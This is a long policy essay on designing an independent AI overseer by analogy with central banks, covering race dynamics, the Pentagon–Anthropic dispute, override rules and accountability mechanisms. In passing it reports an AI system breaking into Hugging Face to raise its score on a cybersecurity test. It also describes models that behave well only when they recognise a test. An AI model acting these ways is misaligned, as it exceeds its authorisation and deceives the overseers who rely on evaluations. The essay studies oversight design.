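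In the model from Laufer and colleagues, weak safety rules can backfire and well-placed ones help. But the model includes only one developer, so it can't show whether a national standard would survive a race with another country.

### Calls for a slowdown

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. This is the reasoning in the race table, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as still expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

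In July an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Senior employees of several AI developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort.

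On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this gives customers less for their money.

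The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that such a suit must be dismissed if it alleges only similar behaviour by competitors, without facts that suggest they agreed to it. Four executives endorsing an idea in public on the same day suggests an agreement more strongly than similar prices do, but it is not a deal about who will slow down and by how much.

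Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from negotiating such a deal. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. In Qi's model, however, adding competitors makes everyone release earlier, which suggests that more competition also carries a risk.

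The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking Congress for regulation. An overseer with legal authority would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys an order has not made an agreement with its rivals. A FINRA-style body with industry members would be more exposed to antitrust claims unless the government supervised it closely. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix brokers' commissions despite antitrust law, because the SEC supervised those rates.

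### Whether the race is as close as it looks

The race table assumes that a country gains a lot by racing alone. If a rushed model might cause a disaster at home, racing alone could be worth 2 instead of 4. B would then prefer to slow down whenever A did, so A could improve the outcome by committing to slow down first. Distrust could still keep both racing, because the worst outcome for either country would still be to slow down while the other raced. Much of the disagreement over unilateral restraint is therefore about how dangerous the technology is to the country that builds it.

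The United States also has some room to slow down. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and in the British institute's comparison, recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that is a fair measure of the gap between the two countries, an American overseer could delay every American developer by two months without losing the country's lead. The American companies would also keep their positions relative to one another. A six-month delay might erase the national lead, although developers who are behind learn partly from the leaders' models and might slow down too.

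Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Those reviews focus largely on forbidden content, however, so they provide little evidence of how much testing for dangerous abilities would slow developers down. The United States offers some evidence on very short pauses, since Anthropic stayed in the leading group despite the eighteen-day Fable 5 restrictions.

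This suggests that politicians should ask how many weeks a particular test would take before rejecting it because of competition with China. A long pause by one country would still have significant drawbacks.

### When the Fed worked for the Treasury

In April 1942 the Fed agreed, at the Treasury's request, to hold the interest rate on three-month government debt at 0.375%. It also capped the rate on long-term government bonds at 2.5%. To do this, the Fed had to buy whatever debt other investors would not buy at those rates, and it paid with newly created money. The government's borrowing therefore largely determined how much money the Fed created.

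No statute required the Fed to cap bond rates, and nobody set a date for the cap to end. The war ended in 1945, but the Treasury wanted to keep the cap because higher rates would make its debt more expensive and reduce the value of bonds the public already owned. Consumer prices rose 17.6% in the year to June 1947, after wartime price controls ended. The Fed regained some freedom over short-term rates that summer but kept holding down long-term rates.

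The Korean War began in June 1950, and by the following February consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 21%. On 31 January 1951 President Truman called the Fed's rate-setting committee to the White House. His staff then announced that the committee had promised to support the government bond market while the emergency lasted. The committee had made no such promise, and Marriner Eccles, a Fed governor and former chair, gave the press the committee's own record of the meeting.

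On 4 March 1951 the Treasury and the Fed announced an agreement, now called the Accord, that let the Fed stop fixing the government's borrowing costs. The Fed had started doing this during the Second World War and continued for five and a half years after the war ended. The Treasury had a conflict of interest, because it was the country's largest borrower and was also the department asking the Fed to keep borrowing cheap. The Pentagon would have a similar conflict if it could overrule an AI overseer, because it buys models from the AI companies being overseen.

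### Overrides written into law

In 1967, after a bitter dispute with the Bank of Canada, Canada passed a law letting the government override the bank by directing its policy. In 1961 the government had tried to remove the bank's governor, James Coyne, partly over his tight monetary policy. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his job vacant, but the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if they disagreed, and that a governor who could not carry out the direction in good conscience should resign.

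Britain and Australia have their own versions.

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 | Bank of Canada Act, section 14 | Reserve Bank Act 1959, section 11 |
| When the government may act | In "extreme economic circumstances", if the public interest requires it | When a disagreement over monetary policy survives consultation | When the Treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree |
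| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | The Governor-General, on the government's advice |
| What becomes public | The order, which goes to Parliament | The directive, at once in the official gazette and then in Parliament | The order, the government's statement and the bank's statement, within 15 sitting days |
| Time limit | 28 days unless both Houses approve, and three months at most | A period stated in the directive | None fixed by the original Act |
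| Times used | Never | Never | Never |

These procedures make a government take public responsibility for overruling its central bank. In Australia, the government must also put the bank's objections before Parliament alongside its own reasons. In 2023, a government-commissioned review recommended repealing the Australian power, but Parliament kept it the following year.

Nobody has used these powers, perhaps because publicity deters ministers, or perhaps because central bankers sometimes give way before a minister has to invoke the law. It is unclear from the record which explanation is right, but a minister who wants a change still has to persuade the bank or overrule it openly.

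### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No comparable procedure existed for the most serious American conflict between national security and limits on a frontier model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

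The Pentagon said that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions on military use. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

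Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth said military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here".

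#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation, but by then neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it.

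On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation two to one. The majority accepted that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

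On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's decision remained in effect after the appeals court ruled.

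The best argument for the Pentagon, which does not depend on sabotage, is that the military can't rely on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, while accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that sells it office furniture from using Claude in its accounts department.

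Unpredictability is also a poor reason for singling out one supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models of its kind.

### What an open override would need

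The law behind the designation that Judge Lin reviewed contained safeguards. It required Hegseth to consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth did not say which milder measures he had considered, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. The designation had no end date, and Congress did not have to vote on it.

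The dispute was over a supplier's terms, since no AI overseer existed. Suppose an overseer had tested Claude and issued an order forbidding anyone to let it choose human targets without a person's approval, and the Pentagon disagreed. An override on the British model could suspend the order immediately for 90 days. The government would have to publicly disclose the override, its end date and the order it suspended.

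The reasons for an override might have to stay secret. Under American law, a president who orders a covert operation abroad must approve it in writing and inform the congressional intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases only eight senior members of Congress. An AI override could work similarly, with the government's reasons and the overseer's objections going to the same members. The members could not repeat what they had read, so voters would learn much less than Canadians would from a published directive, but they would at least know that an override was in force and who had ordered it.

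A time limit means little if the person who imposed the override can renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. An AI override should instead lapse unless Congress passes a law to continue it. This would limit the president more than relying on Congress to cancel an override, since the president could veto the cancellation.

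The overseer would also need its own access to military systems. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so inspectors who visited only the company would have learned almost nothing about military use. The company might also be afraid to help inspectors. In its memo, the Pentagon held it against Anthropic that an executive had questioned how the military was using the company's technology during an operation. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court's decision puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

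Even a short override could do lasting damage if it let a developer publish a model's weights. Overrides should therefore cover only the government's own use of a model.

A president might also avoid the procedure by pressuring the overseer in private. The law could require the overseer to publish any instruction that arrived outside the procedure, much as Eccles published the committee's record in 1951. But a president could immediately dismiss the head of an American AI overseer, which Truman could not lawfully have done to Eccles over a policy disagreement.

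## Earlier attempts to copy central bank independence outside money

Congress has to create an independent AI overseer before a president can override or dismiss it. Since the 1990s, reformers have tried to extend the central bank model to taxes, health care, climate and government budgets. Most of them got only an advisory body or nothing.

### Blinder's question

In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Alan Blinder argued that the case for an independent Fed applies equally well to other policies. He had often defended the Fed's independence on the grounds that monetary policy is fairly technical, takes a long time to work, and has painful effects before it brings benefits. He then noticed that much the same is true of tax, health and environmental policy, which politicians keep under their own control.

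Blinder thought experts should be trusted most with decisions that depend more on technical knowledge than on values, and whose effects arrive long after the next election. He was less sure about decisions that help or hurt particular groups. Lobbying does the most harm in those decisions, which is a reason to give them to experts, but they also involve choosing winners and losers, which is a reason to leave them to politicians. He called this "a genuine dilemma". An AI overseer would face it whenever it ruled against a particular company.

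As an illustration, Blinder sketched a federal tax authority, which Congress never created. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, and how much to redistribute. Presidential appointees, who would serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause, would work out the details, and Congress could then accept or reject the package in a single vote. The authority would have to explain itself more fully than the Fed did, and Congress could take back the authority's power.

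Blinder's best example of the idea in practice was the closing of military bases. Many members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but each fought to keep the local ones. From 1988, Congress let a commission draw up a list of bases to close. Under the 1990 version of the law, the president had to accept or reject the whole list, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress voted all of it down. Five rounds closed more than 350 installations, but after 2005 Congress repeatedly refused the Pentagon's requests for another round. Blinder concluded that politicians may be glad to give up power when the job is to decide who bears losses.

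### Two American health boards

In his 2008 book *Critical*, the former Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle proposed a Federal Health Board modelled on the Fed. Its experts would use medical evidence to decide which treatments federal health programmes should cover. Private insurers would not have to follow its decisions, but Daschle suggested that Congress could limit the tax break for health insurance to plans that did. Barack Obama chose Daschle as health secretary, but Daschle withdrew in February 2009 over unpaid taxes, and Congress never created the board.

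In 2010 Congress did create a narrower body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board. It was meant to limit the cost of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The president would appoint its 15 members and the Senate would confirm them. Despite its name, the board could do much more than advise:

1. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare the projected growth in spending per person with a target. From 2018, the target was the growth of the economy per person plus one percentage point.
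2. If spending was growing too fast, the board had to propose savings equal to the excess, up to a maximum of 1.5% of Medicare spending.
3. The health secretary had to carry out the proposal unless Congress passed another plan that saved as much, or three-fifths of the Senate voted to waive that requirement.
4. If the board produced no proposal, the health secretary had to write one.

For example, if projected growth was 5% and the target was 4%, the board would have had to save about 1% of Medicare spending, or roughly $7 billion in 2017. The law barred the board from rationing care, cutting benefits or charging patients more. It also shielded hospitals from cuts until 2020, so most of the early savings would have come from doctors, drug companies and insurers.

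Healthcare Dive reported that most of the health industry opposed the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB), which some politicians had falsely labelled a "death panel". The American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, says in *Independent Payment Advisory Board* that it "successfully fought" for repeal. Lopez and Sandefur (2018), in *Kudos to Congress for Repealing IPAB!*, objected that unelected members could write rules that became law without a vote of Congress. They had a point, since Congress could not easily refuse to make any cuts, though it could easily replace the board's cuts with others.

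Obama nominated nobody to the Independent Payment Advisory Board, and it never had a member. Medicare spending grew slowly after 2010, and the actuary never had to call for savings, according to healthinsurance.org's *Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*. The House voted 307–111 for repeal in November 2017, and Congress abolished the board in a budget law the following February, AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) reported.

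Congress had tried to prevent this in the 2010 law. The law provided one special route for abolishing the board, a resolution that members had to introduce by 1 February 2017 and pass with three-fifths of each chamber. Members introduced resolutions in time, but Congress did not pass one by the August 2017 deadline. It could still abolish the board by ordinary legislation the next year, because one Congress can't stop a later one from changing the law.

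The case is harder to interpret because spending grew slowly. Even a fully appointed board would have had nothing to do, so nobody learned whether it would have chosen its cuts well. But a precise target and strong legal powers did not protect the board when it had organised opponents and few supporters.

Britain has had something closer to Daschle's board since 1999. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judges whether treatments are worth their cost, and the health service in England normally has to fund the drugs it recommends. The institute has survived many angry campaigns over drugs it rejected. In December 2025, however, ministers agreed as part of a trade deal with the United States to raise the institute's limit on how much to spend for a year of healthy life. The institute's experts still assess the drugs.

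### A central bank for carbon

Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003) argued in *Credible carbon policy* that carbon policy, like monetary policy, suffers from time inconsistency. Suppose a government promises a high carbon tax and companies build wind farms that will be profitable only if the tax lasts. Once the wind farms are built, the government can cut the tax to reduce energy bills. Companies that expect this will build too few.

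Helm and colleagues proposed an independent energy or carbon agency. McGregor, Swales and Winning describe several versions in *The Committee on Climate Change*. An agency with an established reputation could decide for itself how to weigh emissions against jobs and output. An agency without one might get a single goal and a single instrument, such as a carbon tax, or be run by someone who worries about emissions more than the public does. The weakest version would have no instrument and would only monitor the government. Helm and colleagues thought Britain would probably choose that version, and that it would "not be wholly convincing".

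In a later model by Helm and colleagues, which McGregor and colleagues also set out, a government that badly needs money may be tempted to raise the carbon tax above the level it promised after companies have invested, because they can no longer change their technology to avoid it. An official chosen for disliking emissions would then make the broken promise worse.

The European Union caps emissions from power stations and factories and lets companies trade permits to emit. After the 2008 recession, the price of a permit fell from nearly €30 to less than €5 in 2013. In response, the economists Christian de Perthuis and Raphaël Trotignon proposed an independent carbon authority that would adjust the supply of permits, much as a central bank adjusts the supply of money.

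The EU chose an automatic rule instead. Since 2019, a reserve has held back emissions permits when too many are unused and released some when they are scarce. The permit price passed €80 in 2021, although tighter climate targets and expensive gas also pushed it up. Politicians could still intervene. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU agreed to sell some permits early to raise €20 billion for energy projects.

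### The committee that only advises

Britain chose to have an independent body monitor climate policy rather than set it. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead. The government first takes advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, and Parliament votes on the limit. The committee then reports each year on whether the government is on course to meet its carbon budgets.

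McGregor and colleagues call the committee the "inverse" of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, because it advises on the goal and leaves the methods to ministers.

British governments have generally followed the Climate Change Committee's advice on emissions targets. LSE's *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) and the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hot Air* both reach this conclusion, though *Hot Air* questions the quality of the advice. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, covering 2008 to 2022, and in 2026 the government proposed setting the seventh at the level the committee had recommended. A recession and a pandemic also helped reduce emissions, so the committee does not deserve all the credit.

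The record on policy is weaker. In 2025 the Climate Change Committee made 43 priority recommendations to the UK government. A year later, according to its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), ministers had made good progress on eight, moderate progress on 13, insufficient progress on 17 and none on four, and it was too early to judge the last. The committee was assessing the response to its own advice, and one year is a short time to change a heating system or a steelworks. Still, the difference makes political sense, because a minister who accepts a carbon budget for the late 2030s will probably have left office by then, whereas cheaper electricity or new heat pumps have to be paid for now.

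In November 2026 the Climate Change Committee warned the transport secretary against weakening the rule that makes manufacturers sell a rising share of electric cars. Its *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living* (2026) says that weakening the rule would probably make Britain miss its legal climate targets. The committee could publish that warning, but only the government could decide whether to change the rule.

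An advisory body can also lose political support. Before the Climate Change Act passed, the Conservative leader David Cameron pressed the Labour government for a climate bill with an independent body, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*. The Conservative Party's *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) now promises to abolish the "unaccountable" committee and return power to elected politicians. The next general election is due by August 2029. The committee has little power to return, since ministers and Parliament set the carbon budgets. The party also complains about lawsuits, and this complaint has more substance, because the carbon budgets are legally binding and campaigners persuaded the High Court in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting them were unlawful. Governments can also weaken an adviser by cutting its funding. The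 committee's yearly funding fell by 14.7% between 2014–15 and 2016–17, according to IEMA's *UK government warned of legal action for ignoring climate watchdog*.

### Fiscal councils

Governments are tempted to overestimate growth because optimistic forecasts make tax cuts and spending look affordable. More than 50 fiscal councils now forecast public finances or check the government's forecasts. Britain's council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has written the official forecasts since 2010. It also judges whether the government is likely to meet its borrowing targets, but it has no control over taxes or spending.

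In September 2022 the government of Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the government's borrowing costs rose so sharply that the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Truss dismissed the Chancellor, dropped most of the cuts and resigned within weeks. The missing forecast was only one cause, since the cuts were large, interest rates were rising worldwide and pension funds had made risky bets on bonds. Parliament has since required the office to assess any very large tax or spending measure.

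Evidence from other countries is encouraging but limited. Roel Beetsma and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied better with their own budget rules. Countries that already want careful budgets may be more likely to create councils, so the councils may not be the cause. Better forecasts also don't necessarily mean less borrowing. Britain's public debt rose from about two-thirds of GDP in 2010 to about 95% in 2025, though the pandemic and the energy crisis caused much of the rise.

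The American equivalent is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost. Blinder (2024) thinks economists still have little effect on policy, but he calls this office influential. Both offices publish their numbers when legislators are about to decide, so opponents and journalists can use them immediately. CETEx's *Getting back on track* recommends a yearly event in Parliament to bring similar attention to the climate committee's progress reports.

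Hungary is a warning that a fiscal council can gain formal power while losing much of its independence. After the council criticised the new government's budget plans in 2010, the government removed its funding and staff. The government then remade the council with members closer to it and gave the council its strongest power, a formal veto over the budget.

### Comparing the cases

| Body | Measurable goal | Control of an instrument | Who bears the losses | Organised opposition | Decides or advises | Result |
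|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank, on interest rates | Inflation | Interest rate | Borrowers across the economy | Usually weak | Decides | Common in rich democracies |
| Base-closing commission | Rough savings | List that takes effect unless blocked | A few towns | Strong but divided | Nearly decides | Five rounds, then stopped |
| Federal Health Board | No single one | Coverage of treatments | Patients and drug companies | Likely | Would decide | Never created |
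| Medicare payment board | Spending growth | Payment cuts | Doctors, drug companies, insurers | Strong and united | Decides by default | Never staffed, then repealed |
| Carbon agency | Emissions | Tax or permits | Energy users and heavy industry | Likely | Would decide | Not created in Britain or the EU |
| Climate Change Committee | Emissions | None | Ministers choose | Growing | Advises | Working, under threat |
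| Office for Budget Responsibility | Forecast accuracy | None | Ministers choose | Occasional | Decides forecasts, advises on the rest | Working |

In these cases, politicians were more willing to create and keep advisory bodies than bodies that could impose losses on organised groups. Having a measurable goal made less difference than one would expect from the central bank analogy. The Medicare board never held a meeting, even though it had a clearer target than most regulators do.

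These are a few prominent cases, so they can't show how often delegation fails. The base-closing commission imposed painful losses, but each threatened town could hope that other bases would close instead, and the Pentagon wanted the savings. The US Food and Drug Administration has kept unproven drugs off the market for decades despite a powerful industry. Congress gave it that power in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and left the agency under the president's control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor and had more protection from the president than the FDA. Its predecessor began licensing before private companies had reactors to defend.

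This pattern suggests that the easiest AI body to create would be one that tests models and publishes the results. Governments would probably accept its advice about distant goals more readily than its advice to delay a profitable model this month. A body that could block models would face richer opponents than the base-closing commission did. Those opponents might be less united than the Medicare board's, because AI developers have asked for a regulator, which the health industry never did in the case of the Medicare board, and because an order against one developer helps its rivals. An order to shut down a widely used model would also anger the hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and they have representatives in every district.

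Passing a law would therefore be only an early step. If a president nominated nobody to an AI board, its powers might go unused or pass to a cabinet secretary, as the Medicare board's powers would have passed to one. A serious AI accident could quickly change the politics, as the 1937 poisonings did for drug regulation, but the legislature would then design the overseer in a hurry and with one kind of accident in mind.

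## Which accountability mechanisms could transfer

A legislature that creates an AI overseer, even one that only tests models and publishes the results, will need ways to assess its performance. Central banks have developed several. Some depend on things an AI overseer would lack, such as a numerical target, but others require very little and could transfer almost unchanged.

### A public remit

The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target in a public letter, called a remit, which it must renew at least once a year. As chancellor, Rachel Reeves copied hers to the chairs of two parliamentary committees. Many other countries review their remits perhaps every five years, according to the Bank's December 2026 evidence to MPs, which Financial News reported.

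An inflation remit is easy to write because it contains one number. The Chancellor's letter to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee is a closer model for AI, because the committee watches for risks to the whole financial system and has no numerical goal. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) restates the committee's objectives, which are to help protect financial stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. It then lists subjects the Chancellor wants the committee to work on, such as risks from investment funds and other non-bank firms.

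Letters like this tend to accumulate requests. In the 2026 letter, Healey also told the committee to "target improving access to home ownership", provided this did not endanger stability. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the economist David Aikman told MPs that these letters had come to put far more weight on secondary objectives since the first one in 2013, which he thought could distract the Bank from its main job.

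An AI remit would attract similar requests, since a minister who wanted more data centres could ask the overseer to support investment. The law could limit the remit to priorities and tolerated levels of risk, and forbid ministers from naming a particular company or model. The remit would also need renewing every year, because at METR's latest rate the length of task that AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. A five-year remit would be out of date for most of its term.

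In the United States, a remit could not stop a president from privately instructing an overseer whose head the president can dismiss. Congress could write the remit into law, but it often fails to pass even its annual spending bills on time. If the remit were public, outsiders could still compare the overseer's behaviour with it.

### The open letter

When British inflation is more than one percentage point away from 2%, the governor must write to the Chancellor and publish the letter. Inflation reached 3.3% in March 2026. In his letter, Bailey (2026) blamed the rapidly rising price of services and energy prices, which had risen after war in the Middle East restricted a major shipping route. He expected inflation to average 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third. His committee had kept its interest rate at 3.75%, and he promised that inflation would return to 2% in the "medium term".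 The Chancellor's reply was dated the same day (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026).

A governor faces no penalty for having to write the letter. The letter is useful mainly because it contains forecasts that anyone can check later. Inflation in August, for example, turned out to be 3.1%. Bond prices also show daily how much inflation investors expect, so a governor soon learns whether they believe the letter's explanation.

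In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from the target to require a letter perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but Financial News reports that the first letter took ten years to arrive. Letters have since become common. There were at least five exchanges in the 15 months between June 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025) and September 2026 (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026). People pay less attention to a letter that comes every quarter, so the choice of trigger matters.

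An AI overseer could not copy the letter unchanged, because it would have no single target to miss and would depend on companies for most of the figures and for any improvement. A letter about AI would therefore need several triggers, measurements from someone other than the overseer, and an account from any developer involved.

### An illustrative remit letter

No government has proposed the following letter, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a British minister writes to an AI overseer each January and copies the letter to a parliamentary committee. The overseer's first goal is to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below a level Parliament has chosen. Subject to that, it should let useful models reach the public quickly. The minister names three indicators.

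| Indicator | Who measures it | Aim | The overseer must write if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that the overseer catches | An outside tester | 18 of 20 each quarter | It misses five or more |
| Serious incidents per million agent tasks | Developers, with an auditor checking samples | No more than 2 | The rate for a quarter exceeds 3 |
| Models in use, even internally, before the overseer has finished a planned review | An auditor with access to company logs | None | A model has been in use for 30 days without one |

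An overseer that catches 90% of faults on average would miss five or more out of 20 in about 4% of quarters, or roughly once every six years. One that catches 70% would miss that many in about three of every four quarters. A single letter would therefore be mildly worrying, and a series of them would be strong evidence of a poor overseer.

The last indicator adapts a proposal by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, to publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry that developers will start on the next model before anyone has resolved concerns about the last one, a backlog they call "review debt". They don't treat the comparison of build and review times as a measure of safety, because a long review can still be poor.

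Now suppose the overseer misses six of the 20 faults planted between July and September. Its chair has 30 days to publish a letter to the minister and the committee. The letter must contain:

- the figures, and who measured them
- the cause of the failure, with a statement from any developer involved
- what the overseer will change, and the name of the person responsible
- a dated forecast that outsiders can check
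- a list of what the chair has left out, with a reason and a release date for each item
- any board member's disagreement.

The chair might explain that four of the missed faults were in models that behaved well only when they recognised a test, and that inspectors had relied on one method to detect this. The chair could promise a second method by January and forecast no more than three misses in the following quarter. The minister would have to reply in public, and could use the reply to announce a change to the next remit but not to order the overseer to approve a model.

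### Named votes and reasons

Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee vote as individuals. The committee's original design provided for published minutes and a record of each member's vote, according to the Economics Observatory. Since November 2025, the minutes have also included a short statement of reasons from every member. MPs can therefore ask individual members to defend their votes.

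A board that ruled on AI models could publish the same information. Doing so would have prevented some of the confusion of June 2026, when outsiders could not tell whether any official had decided to delay GPT-5.6. But the British system also depends on fixed terms, which let members disagree without losing their jobs. An American president who disliked a vote to block a friendly company's model would know which members to dismiss, and members might respond by making every vote unanimous. Congress could require the president to give reasons for a dismissal, as it does for the inspectors general who investigate federal agencies, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without the required notice.

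Companies make most of the important decisions about frontier models, so naming only the overseer's officials would not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record, before they act, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, including anyone who overrode a warning. Only the supervisor would see who had objected, so that a junior engineer could object safely.

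Naming officials can also make them too cautious, because voters would remember the one who approved a disastrous model much longer than the one who delayed a useful medicine. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge officials on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, whatever happened afterwards. This standard is fair, but it would be hard to apply in an inquiry after a catastrophe.

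### Releasing secrets later

The Fed publishes minutes of its rate-setting meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. The Bank of England waits eight years to publish its transcripts. The Fed also names the banks that used its ordinary lending facility, but only after about two years, when the news is unlikely to start a run.

Even delayed publication changes how people behave. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared transcripts from before and after, and reported in 2018 that less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more.

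A fixed publication delay suits monetary policy because a five-year-old argument about interest rates no longer moves markets. Information about AI stays sensitive for very different lengths of time. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. A training method might be worth hiding from competitors for a year or two. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would be as harmful in 2046 as today.

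An AI overseer should set a release date for each item it withholds, and publish most of its reasoning well within five years, while the officials responsible are still in office. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, a company could keep the evidence for a decision secret for a stated reason and period, but never the fact that it had made the decision. A small amount of material would have to stay secret indefinitely, and someone outside the overseer should check periodically that this amount isn't growing.

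### Outside reviews after failure

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above anything the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported that the Bank had forecast about as well as other central banks and British private forecasters, but that its staff were struggling with outdated software. He made 12 recommendations, including to make more use of scenarios showing how the economy might develop under different assumptions.

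The Bank says it is carrying out all 12 of the review's recommendations, according to Financial News, and it published its first report evaluating its own forecasts in January 2026. Bailey's letter that April discussed three scenarios for energy prices. The review had visible effects, though they took about two years. However, the Bank commissioned the review itself, and the review covered forecasting without judging whether the Bank should have raised interest rates sooner.

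When Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024, he could compare years of forecasts with what had happened. An AI overseer could build a similar record by publishing probabilities, such as a 20% chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak in a certain model within 30 days. After dozens of models, a reviewer could check whether the events the overseer gave a 20% chance had happened about a fifth of the time. The forecasts would have to be about fairly common events, because catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check.

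Apart from such a record, an outside review needs only a capable reviewer with access to the evidence, which would require security clearance and a right to see company records. The law should specify which events trigger a review, because officials have little reason to investigate themselves. Nobody was required to commission a review of the order against Fable 5, and no full review took place. Another useful rule, from American air-crash investigations, bars courts from admitting the investigators' final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to speak frankly.

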